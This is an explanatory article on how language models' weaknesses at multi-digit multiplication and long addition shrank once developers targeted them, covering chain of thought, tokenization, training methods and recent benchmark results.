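# AI weaknesses that collapsed quickly once developers targeted them

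## How models produce answers, and what counts as a quick collapse

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters) until it predicts well what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions. By the early 2020s such models could write fluent essays and working code, but they regularly got products of long numbers wrong, miscounted the letters in common words and solved few problems from mathematics competitions. Some of these failures shrank or disappeared within a year or two of developers starting to work on them. Others lasted much longer, even though developers worked on them too.

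Whether a model still has a weakness depends a good deal on how it is tested. Because of the way models compute, one that gets a sum wrong when it has to answer immediately can get the same sum right when it is allowed to write out its working.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters or digits long, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* gives the numbers for a common question, how many R's there are in "strawberry". OpenAI's GPT-4o receives that question as eight numbers, one of which, 101830, stands for "strawberry" and the space before it. That number doesn't show the word's three R's, so the model can answer only if its training has somehow linked the token to its spelling.

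Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce the next token by passing these numbers through a stack of layers, each performing a fixed series of calculations. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. The number of layers is the same for every question, so the token after "2+2=" gets as many layers of computation as the token after a multiplication of two twelve-digit numbers.

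Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, cite proofs that a standard transformer cannot solve some simple problems if it answers immediately, such as telling whether a network connects two given points. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a tighter bound. Without intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that logic circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows only moderately as the input gets longer. Even deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones lies outside AC⁰. The theorems give a reason to expect trouble with multiplication as the numbers get longer, but because they concern inputs of unlimited length, they do not prove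 that a particular model must fail on a particular five-digit product.

A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called its chain of thought. Each token in the chain takes another pass through the layers and becomes input for later tokens, so the chain adds computation and stores partial results. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that its internal representation widens slightly as inputs get longer. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the steps help little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add clear new abilities if it grows in proportion to the length.

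Models can also add computation without writing out steps. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times before producing a token, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results in which such loops match or beat written steps. Computation per token is fixed in the ordinary design, but another design could change that.

A model also has to learn which steps to write. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter article from September 2024, works through the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. That exact sum probably never appeared in the training text, so the model can't recall the answer. But "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" probably did appear, and a model can get the answer, 6, by breaking the sum into six such steps.

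Developers have two main ways of teaching this. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply worked answers and train the model to copy them token by token. This training penalizes even harmless rewording, so if the worked answer has "2+2=4", then "two and two make four" is treated as just as wrong as "2+2=5". Longer solutions are also more likely to go wrong. With a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, a fifty-step solution comes out right only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a model that has copied only error-free solutions has had no practice in recovering from a mistake.

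Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from the model's own attempts. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out one round of it:

1. The training program draws a question Q.
2. The model writes several candidate solutions, a₁ to a_G.
3. A checking program V marks each one: rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that solutions marked 1 become more likely and solutions marked 0 less likely.

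This kind of training requires a way to check the result, but nobody has to supply the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model, and it is the usual way to make a reasoning model, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method applies only where a program can verify the output objectively, and correct attempts may be so rare that training has little to reinforce.

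Finally, a developer can connect the model to ordinary software. The model writes a line of code, and another program runs it to do the multiplication and returns the result as text. The model still has to set up the right calculation.

### Three test conditions

These differences give three ways of putting the same question:

- In the **answer-only condition** the model must give the answer at once, with no written reasoning and no tools.
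- In the **reasoning condition** it may write out intermediate steps before answering, but has no tools.
- In the **tool condition** it may run code or call a calculator.

A University of Illinois course notebook from spring 2026, in which students build a tiny language model that adds, shows 82+78 with and without working. In the answer-only form, the model goes straight to 160. If it writes digit by digit, it has to write the leading digits before the last one, but they depend on the carry from the last column, because 8+7 makes 15 and becomes 16 only when 2+8 carries a one. A model that does not work out the carry in time will write 150. In the reasoning form, it writes 2+8=10, carry 1, then 8+7+1=16, and only then 160. Each step requires only single-digit addition, and the carry is already in the text. So the same model can fail on the sum in one form and pass in the other. With a tool,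 it need only write "82+78" as code and copy the result. Large models now get a sum this small right in any condition, so longer numbers are needed to show a difference between the conditions.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, reported results for one model, OpenAI's Codex, in all three. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by swapping one number in each question for a random integer of up to seven digits. These are the shares of problems that Codex solved:

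| Condition | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Tool (Python) | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Large numbers hurt Codex's performance mostly when it had to do the arithmetic itself. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of written solutions to the small-number and large-number versions of the same question. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, which suggests that the main problem was the calculation.

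Codex is long out of date, but newer models show the same gap between conditions. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested newer models on single calculations. The models without long reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division, and the better results took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Something similar seems to hold well beyond arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can manage without written reasoning. That length has doubled about half as fast as the length that an earlier study, by Kwa and colleagues, found for software tasks with written reasoning. The two studies used different kinds of task, so the ratio is rough. Redwood attributes most gains since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to reasoning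 that models write out.

A claim that a model can now do a task is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions of the test. When OpenAI (2025) announced its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it reported competition scores that the models had reached with a Python interpreter and warned readers not to compare them with the scores of models without tools. Even a model's name may not identify the condition. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* announcement of February 2025 describes a single model with a standard mode and an "extended thinking" mode. Programmers can cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000, and a score in the extended mode may depend on that cap.

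### Weakness, targeting and quick collapse

A *weakness* is a kind of question that the leading models of the day often get wrong on a stated test, under a stated condition. Long multiplication without writing out the steps is a separate weakness from long multiplication with the steps written out, and developers can fix one without fixing the other.

*Targeting* means that developers deliberately work on one specific weakness, as shown by their stated aims, dedicated data or rewards, or special instructions to the model. Building a larger model, or training it on more text of every kind, does not count as targeting, even if the weakness shrinks as a result.

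A *quick collapse* is a fall from frequent to rare failure, on a stated test and under a stated condition, within about two years of developers starting to target the weakness. No agreed number separates "frequent" from "rare", but a change from missing more than half the questions to missing fewer than one in ten is a clear case. Smaller changes should be reported with their figures. Requiring zero errors would be too strict because widely used tests contain faulty questions. A low error rate on a known test doesn't establish whether developers have made a patch, which covers the familiar examples, or a general repair, which carries over to new ones.

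A *resistant weakness* is one that developers demonstrably targeted but that did not collapse quickly. A *neglected weakness* also persists, but there is no known serious work on it.

The two-year limit is an arbitrary convention, and it is generous by the field's recent standards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, models now reach the ceiling within months on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years.

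Whether a collapse counts as quick depends more on when the count starts than on the time limit chosen. Suppose that researchers describe a failure in 2019, developers start working on it in 2023, and it is gone by the end of 2024. That is a quick collapse if we count from the start of the work, but the weakness lasted more than five years after its discovery. Counting from discovery is a poor way to measure how hard the problem was, because it includes years when nobody tried to fix it. Counting from the start of the work requires a date that outsiders seldom see. Companies may begin long before they publish anything, which makes the collapse look faster than it was. Developers may also leave a failure alone until they have a method that seems likely to work. If so, the weaknesses they target are partly the ones that were already likely to be fixed quickly.

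### Evidence that developers targeted a weakness

Companies reveal little about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders mostly have to infer from indirect evidence whether developers targeted a weakness. Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

Timing is the weakest evidence that developers targeted a particular failure. When a failure becomes a popular joke and the next model no longer makes the mistake, targeting and general improvement explain the change equally well.

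Special instructions are better evidence that a developer targeted a weakness, because somebody had to write them. Companies place a standing text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation with their chatbots. The blog post *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) quotes a passage from the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude that instructs it to number each word or letter before answering when someone asks for a count. This shows that Anthropic knew about the failure and acted on it. But such an instruction changes the product, not the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to these texts apply to its website and phone apps but not to the interface programmers use to reach the same models.

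The follow-up post *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) reports that the counting instruction was gone from Claude 4's prompt, yet the model still did not fall for the strawberry question. The blogger concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fix into training, through reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable guess, but a general improvement in the model would have produced the same evidence.

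Training data or rewards dedicated to a task are more direct evidence that developers targeted it. For *Task Contamination* (2023), researchers searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of the tasks in common tests. One of the tests, RTE, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Alpaca's data held no examples of it, and Alpaca scored 3.1% above LLaMA. Vicuna's data held 33, and Vicuna scored 10.6% above. The two models differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap, but a few dozen may be enough to change a score. The examples don't prove intent, because Vicuna's data came from conversations that users had shared, which may have included them by chance. A dedicated reward is stronger evidence of intent, because someone has to write the program that checks the answers.

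A developer's stated aim is enough to establish intent. In the Claude 3.7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science and had shifted its focus to real-world tasks. "Somewhat less" implies that competition problems had been a target and still were to a degree. However, companies choose which aims to publicize, and a stated aim is not evidence that the work had any effect.

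To show that targeting caused an improvement, one needs a larger gain on the targeted task than on similar tasks that nobody targeted. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is an early example. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI concentrated on mathematics and programming, where answers are objectively right or wrong and software can often generate new problems and their answers. The model was far better than its rivals at reasoning about mathematics and science, but not noticeably better at reasoning about language. General progress alone would not produce such an uneven result. However, this was one journalist's judgment, based partly on homemade puzzles, and language puzzles are only loosely similar to mathematics. The inference would be stronger with closer comparisons, such as between two kinds of arithmetic when developers trained the model on only one.

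Such comparisons matter because models have been improving at nearly everything at once. Stanford HAI reports that scores rose in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. With progress this broad, a weakness might well have shrunk even if nobody had targeted it, and a developer who was working on it would get credit for the general improvement.

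*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that one model may outscore another because its training included more of the test task, not because it is more capable. One remedy is to train every model on the task before comparing them. If the gap closes after this training, most of it came from familiarity with the task. For reasoning tasks, however, the result can vary considerably with the choice of training material.

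### Hard cases

Some weaknesses disappear as a by-product of other training. Google DeepMind researchers tested Veo 3, a video generator, on visual tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Stanford HAI reports that across more than 18,000 generated videos, Veo 3 showed some ability to find the edges of objects, model buoyancy and solve mazes. These gains are not collapses, because specialized models still did better on most of the tasks. Even if failure had become rare, the change would not meet the definition, however fast it came, because developers had not targeted these tasks.

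It is harder to decide whether developers targeted a weakness when the training that reduced it was aimed at a different skill. Suppose developers reward a model for correct mathematics, and it learns to write careful steps that also help it count letters. Letter counting qualifies as targeted only if there is separate evidence that developers targeted it, such as the instruction in Claude's prompt.

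Whether a weakness in arithmetic has collapsed can depend on whether the model is allowed to use a tool. Codex scored 5.0% on GSM-Hard in the answer-only condition and 61.2% in the tool condition. Gao and colleagues changed only the examples in the prompt and added a Python interpreter, leaving Codex itself unchanged. A weakness can thus collapse when the model has a tool and remain when it doesn't. For someone who needs the product of two numbers, the tool condition is the one that matters. The model still has to use the tool well, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini when and how to do so. But relying on tools can also lead researchers to neglect a weakness that developers once targeted. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), reliance on outside tools increasingly overshadows research into models' own arithmetic.

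Developers may simply have neglected analog clock reading. On ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs, the best model in March 2026 read about half the clocks correctly, against about 90% for people. There is a little evidence that the weakness is resistant. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. But one academic experiment with 5,000 images is a small effort compared with what a large company can put into a weakness it cares about, and the Stanford report mentions no such effort on clocks. A company could have made one without publishing it, so the label "neglected" is always provisional, but it fits the published evidence better than "resistant" does. If clock reading has been neglected,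 the low score is a poor guide to how well models would do once a developer targeted it.

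## Multi-digit arithmetic

Researchers have studied arithmetic since the first large language models appeared, unlike clock reading. Schoolchildren learn to do long multiplication in small steps on paper, but a language model that has to answer at once must do all the steps inside its layers before it writes the first digit.

### Why a long product is hard to produce at once

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the schoolbook method as a rule for each digit of the answer. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Column k of the product then has:

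- a column sum, sₖ = Σ aᵢ·bⱼ, which adds up the products of all pairs of digits with i + j = k
- an answer digit, cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, which is the last digit of the column's total
- a carry, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋, which is the same total without its last digit

Nothing carries into the units column, so r₋₁ = 0. For 47 × 86, the digits are a₁ = 4, a₀ = 7, b₁ = 8 and b₀ = 6:

| Column k | Column sum sₖ | Total with incoming carry | Digit cₖ | Carry rₖ |
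|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the bottom row up, the digits give 4042.

As with 82 + 78, the model has to write the leading digit first, but this method produces it last. In a product, that digit can depend on every digit of both factors. For example, changing 86 to 85 in 47 × 86 changes the answer from 4042 to 3995.

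The work also grows quickly with length. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes 4 single-digit products, two four-digit numbers take 16, and two ten-digit numbers take 100. The carries get bigger too. Adding two numbers never produces a carry of more than 1. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, in which the tens column comes to 162, the incoming 8 makes it 170, and 17 carries over.

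Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models nearly 17,000 products in the answer-only condition. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both factors had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% for three digits by four. Wrong answers from another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. So even when it missed the exact answer, the model had a good estimate of the product's size and some information about its digits. The odd-even pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from Gemma and Meta's Llama, so it may not be a general feature of language models.

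Adding up the digit products seems to be harder than finding them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters, trained to split problems such as 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and write out each part. It got the digit products and the zeros right but gave the correct final answer 0.0% of the time, because it had to sum as many as nine terms in a single step. The same network was nearly perfect at adding two numbers.

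Workload has a similar effect on larger models. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures a problem's load as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, since zeros reduce the work. Accuracy fell sharply as the load grew and was often close to zero above a load of 100.

### Early scores and early repairs

OpenAI reported GPT-3's arithmetic scores by number of digits when it introduced the model in 2020. Given a few solved examples in the prompt, and without writing out any steps, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, about 80% of the three-digit ones, a quarter of the four-digit ones and under a tenth of the five-digit ones. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

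In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a long addition, including the carries, in what they called a scratchpad. The models became much better at it. The following year, other researchers showed that large models would write such steps without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples.

Writing out the steps did not solve the problem. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplication problems right but only 4% of four-digit ones. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Dziri and colleagues traced the drop to interactions between digits, whose number grows with the square of the length. They argued that transformers mostly match pieces of calculations seen in training and do not learn the procedure. If so, each extra digit would bring in combinations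 that the training data covered less well.

Other researchers blamed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. OpenAI's recent tokenizers split a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In the sum 8765 + 4321 = 13086, the model receives 876|5 and 432|1 and has to write 130|86, so the groups in the answer do not line up with those in the question. Grouping from the right gives 8|765 + 4|321 = 13|086, and the last groups line up. Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group from the right (described in Bie, Dick and colleagues, *AI-rithmetic*, 2026).

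Position encodings, the labels that mark where each token stands in a transformer's input, cause a related problem. Ordinary labels count from the start of the text, so they don't show that the units digits of two numbers belong together. Several research groups designed labels that mark each digit's place within its number.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reviews the results of scratchpads, position labels and changes of format. Together, these methods let transformers handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. Someone who has learned to add on paper can add numbers of any length, limited only by patience and occasional slips.

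### What written steps make possible

Under the theorem that limits immediate answers to the class AC⁰, a model answering immediately cannot determine whether the number of ones is odd or even for strings of arbitrary length. It cannot multiply numbers of arbitrary length either, because multiplication can be used to count ones.

To count the ones in the string 101, put a zero between its digits, which gives 10001. Then multiply by 10101, which has a one in every place where the string could have one:

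10001 × 10101 = 101020101

The middle digit is 2, the number of ones in the string. The middle column adds one product for each digit of the string, and the zeros keep neighboring columns from interfering. The same method works for longer strings with wider gaps. A transformer that could multiply numbers of any length in a single pass could therefore also tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, which the theorem rules out.

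Writing out intermediate steps removes this barrier. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² elementary operations, and a chain of thought of about that length is enough in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers whose number of steps is polynomial in the input's length (at most some fixed power of it) can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and long multiplication is among the easier of these.

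These theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Training still has to find that setting, and this turned out to be the main difficulty on four-digit numbers.

### A small model that learned to multiply

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with only two layers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. Each layer had four attention heads, which pick out particular tokens and copy information from them. The researchers wrote every number with its units digit first, so that the model would produce the digits in the order in which the carries arise.

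Standard fine-tuning trained the model only on questions and answers. It got under 1% of products completely right, even though about 81% of its digits were correct. The scores stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and were no better after 60. A model with 12 layers did just as badly.

The researchers then trained the same small network with implicit chain of thought, a method Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first the training examples included written working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408, followed by the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. The model then got 100% of the 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. Two layers are thus enough for four-digit products, but the model trained only on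 questions and answers had not learned a solution, even though the other model's training ended with examples in the same format.

To see what the successful model had learned, Bai and colleagues traced which tokens its attention heads picked out. The first layer calculates products of pairs of digits and stores them at various positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves them as needed. The digit c₂, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and the carry from the columns before it. The first layer stores a₂b₀ at the position of the token b₀, and both a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. When the model is about to write c₂, heads in the second layer read from those positions.

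Two other tests supported this account. In the first, the researchers replaced single digits in the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful model, every question digit that should affect the middle digits of the answer did so, while in the failed model some had no effect. In the second, a linear formula recovered the column total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, much more accurately from the successful model's internal numbers than from the failed model's.

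The successful model also represented the ten digits as the corners of two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. Such a representation would make it easy to get a digit's parity right but its exact value wrong. Qwen3.5-2B made this kind of mistake, though nobody has shown that it uses the same geometry.

During standard fine-tuning, the model learned the first two digits, c₀ and c₁, and the leading digit c₇ almost immediately. It later learned c₂, but never learned c₃ to c₆. These middle digits need the most information. For c₃ alone, the model has to add four digit products and a carry that depends on six others. The leading digit is easier because a rough estimate of the product usually gives it. Eventually the only errors left to correct were in the middle digits, but further training didn't reduce them. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local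 optimum, where no small change to its parameters helps even though better settings exist.

They tested this diagnosis by changing what the training rewarded. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. They added a second term to it:

L = L_LM + λ·L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and λ is the weight on the added term, L_aux. L_aux is the average squared difference between the true column total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, and an estimate read from attention heads in the second layer. With this added term, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written-out intermediate steps.

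Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the added term works only for multiplication, and writing it requires knowing the column formula. The experiment is still strong evidence about the cause of the failure. Information about the intermediate totals taught the model the procedure after correct answers alone had failed to, even though software can check a product instantly.

Their claim that size does not help is weaker. They tested nothing larger than 12 layers, and they cite work by Yang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95% accuracy, which is too low for reliable arithmetic but far better than under 1%.

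### Whether the layout of the digits is to blame

Bai and colleagues describe the difficulty as long-range dependency, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on many digits scattered through the text. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and is not part of multiplication. When multiplication is worked out by hand on paper, each step involves only a few neighboring digits.

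Wei laid out the multiplication of two binary numbers as a grid, with the product aᵢ·bⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, the values move diagonally toward one edge, where they add up, and any carry moves to the next cell. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbors. Wei then trained a neural cellular automaton, a tiny network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell. It had 321 parameters, and its training numbers were two to six bits (binary digits) long. It made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, which is over 1,200 decimal digits.

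However, transformers failed on the same grid. They learned a single step perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei's explanation is that the layout and the architecture have to match, so changing only one does not test the idea. That makes it hard to tell how much of the automaton's success comes from the layout. The grid already contains the digit products, so the encoding has done part of the multiplication. The automaton also takes about n + 2 steps on n-bit numbers, so it gets more computation as the problem grows, unlike a transformer in the answer-only condition.

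The two accounts conflict less than Wei's title suggests. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for transformers that read digits in a line, which include every model Bai and colleagues studied and nearly every chatbot. The better-supported part of Wei's argument is that multiplication becomes easy when a system can repeat small local steps as often as it needs. Papazov and colleagues provide separate evidence. Their small networks, which read and write one cell of an unlimited grid at a time, learned decimal multiplication from 10,000 step-by-step demonstrations with factors of at most five digits. The networks then passed tests with factors of up to 1,000 digits.

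Wei also reviews a result by Qiu and colleagues, who trained a transformer to multiply five-digit numbers directly, raising its accuracy from 0% to 99.9% without changing to a grid. They combined techniques such as writing the answer in reverse, adding layers and training on short numbers before long ones. The improvement held only for numbers of a fixed length and did not extend to longer ones by itself.

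### Scores on longer products

The large companies' models improved at multiplication mainly by writing out their working. In *Why ChatGPT struggles with math*, a November 2024 interview with AIhub, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication. The reasoning model o1 struggled mainly with numbers longer than nine digits. Deng, who helped develop implicit chain of thought, still considered this a major flaw, since a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit ones.

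S. Anand's *LLM Mental Math* (2025) tracks how newer models do on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Each model attempts each problem five times. In the June 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks. The 35 answers come from five attempts at each of only seven problems, which had been public for a year. The hardest problem multiplies the digits 1 to 9 in descending order by the same digits in ascending order. This is a well-known curiosity, so a model may have memorized the answer. The comparison with 2025 is also unreliable for this problem. No model was marked correct on it in Anand's first round, but the software had rounded the expected answer and may have marked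 correct replies as wrong. Anand later corrected the answer but did not rerun the older models.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a better test, from October 2026. Its 220 problems, fixed in advance, were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems for each length. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. Memorization cannot explain this, because any training text could contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of 20-digit numbers.

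Weaker models have not caught up. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, solved between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems. They failed mostly because they used up their tokens on long sums and products before reaching an answer. Writing out the steps evidently helps only models that can carry them out reliably, since the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems when it answered at once and only 3 when it wrote out its working.

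The results also count against the idea that the transformer architecture caused earlier failures. Patil and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add up a list of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4, and to show their steps. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, even though the test accepted any answer within 0.5%. Patil and colleagues called this a limit of the transformer architecture that more data or parameters could not remove. Three newer models, however, made no errors when multiplying two 20-digit numbers, which involves 400 digit products by the schoolbook method. The companies have not published those models' designs, but a change in how the models were trained to write their steps is a simpler explanation than a new architecture.

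Progress has been much slower when models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off reasoning in 13 large models and began each reply with "Answer:" so that a number had to follow. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of products of two four-digit numbers right after seeing ten solved examples. It scored close to zero on another task with five to seven nested operations.

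The Qwen result suggests that very large models learn much of what Bai and colleagues' small networks could not learn from answers alone. But six years after GPT-3 struggled with two-digit products, the Qwen model got almost one in ten four-digit products wrong when it had to answer immediately. When models could write out their working, the best ones went from struggling beyond nine digits to making no errors at 20 digits in about two years.

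The weakness in multiplication collapsed quickly when models wrote out their working, at least for the leading models and products of up to 20 digits. It is less clear that developers targeted multiplication. Academic researchers did so openly, but public evidence indicates that the companies trained reasoning models on mathematics in general, and better multiplication may have been a by-product.

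### Errors in long addition

Addition takes much less work than multiplication, since each column has only two digits and a carry of at most 1, but models kept getting long sums wrong. *AI-rithmetic*, a paper by Bie and colleagues at Google, tested models on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. The prompt gave the sum and added "Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when it could run code, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes even at 20 digits.

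Bie and colleagues' prompt suggests that they tested the answer-only condition, but some of the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can reason in text that users don't see. The researchers do not say that they switched this off. The scores are therefore reliable evidence of what a user would have got from that prompt, but not of what the models could do in a single step.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with their digits in the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column whose total is 9, or fails to carry from one whose total is 10. If it fails to carry in 11 + 19, for example, its answer begins with a 2 instead of a 3.

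| Model | Digits per token | Errors due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Misalignment results partly from how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short group at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned digits by three places, the length of a full token, while the Google models were typically off by one. However, the models that use one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

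Close carries look more like independent slips. Suppose that a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. If a sum has n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Two random digits add up to 8, 9 or 10 with probabilities of 9%, 10% and 9%, and a carry arrives from the right about half the time. The total is therefore 9 in about 9.5% of columns and 10 in another 9.5%, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. If p is 1%, an assumed value, the model gets this hardest step of addition right 99% of the time, but gets only 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83% of 100-digit sums right. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries, and accuracy drops to 15%.

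Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 close carries. If the slips are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first mistake should be p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results often came close to this pattern, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so their slips were not fully independent.

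*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives evidence from inside the models that fits this account. When a model got a carry wrong, its internal state was usually near the boundary between two possible digits, as if a small disturbance had pushed it across. Other kinds of errors were more scattered. The explanation does not extend to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted a similar model of noisy carries to two-digit products, it predicted the errors worse than a flat average did. Each column in a multiplication combines several products and a large carry, so a mistake there can start in many places.

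Running code removed nearly all addition errors. With code execution switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result. It still failed occasionally when it did not use the tool or copied the answer incorrectly.

Bie and colleagues concluded that reliable addition without tools would need new model designs, data and training strategies. Eight months later, in Mohsenvand's test, the three leading models made no mistakes on sums shorter than 300 digits. These models were newer and had ample room to write out their working, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference. On the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol made 3 mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5 made 4 and Gemini 4 Argon made 13. Even if all of GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes were close carry errors, they would imply a p of only about 0.06%. Its wrong answers were complete and looked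 just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

More testing cannot rule out such errors. Mohsenvand proved that when each step can depend on all the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness at every length. For any such set, one can construct a model that passes every test but fails on a longer problem. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other real model must fail.

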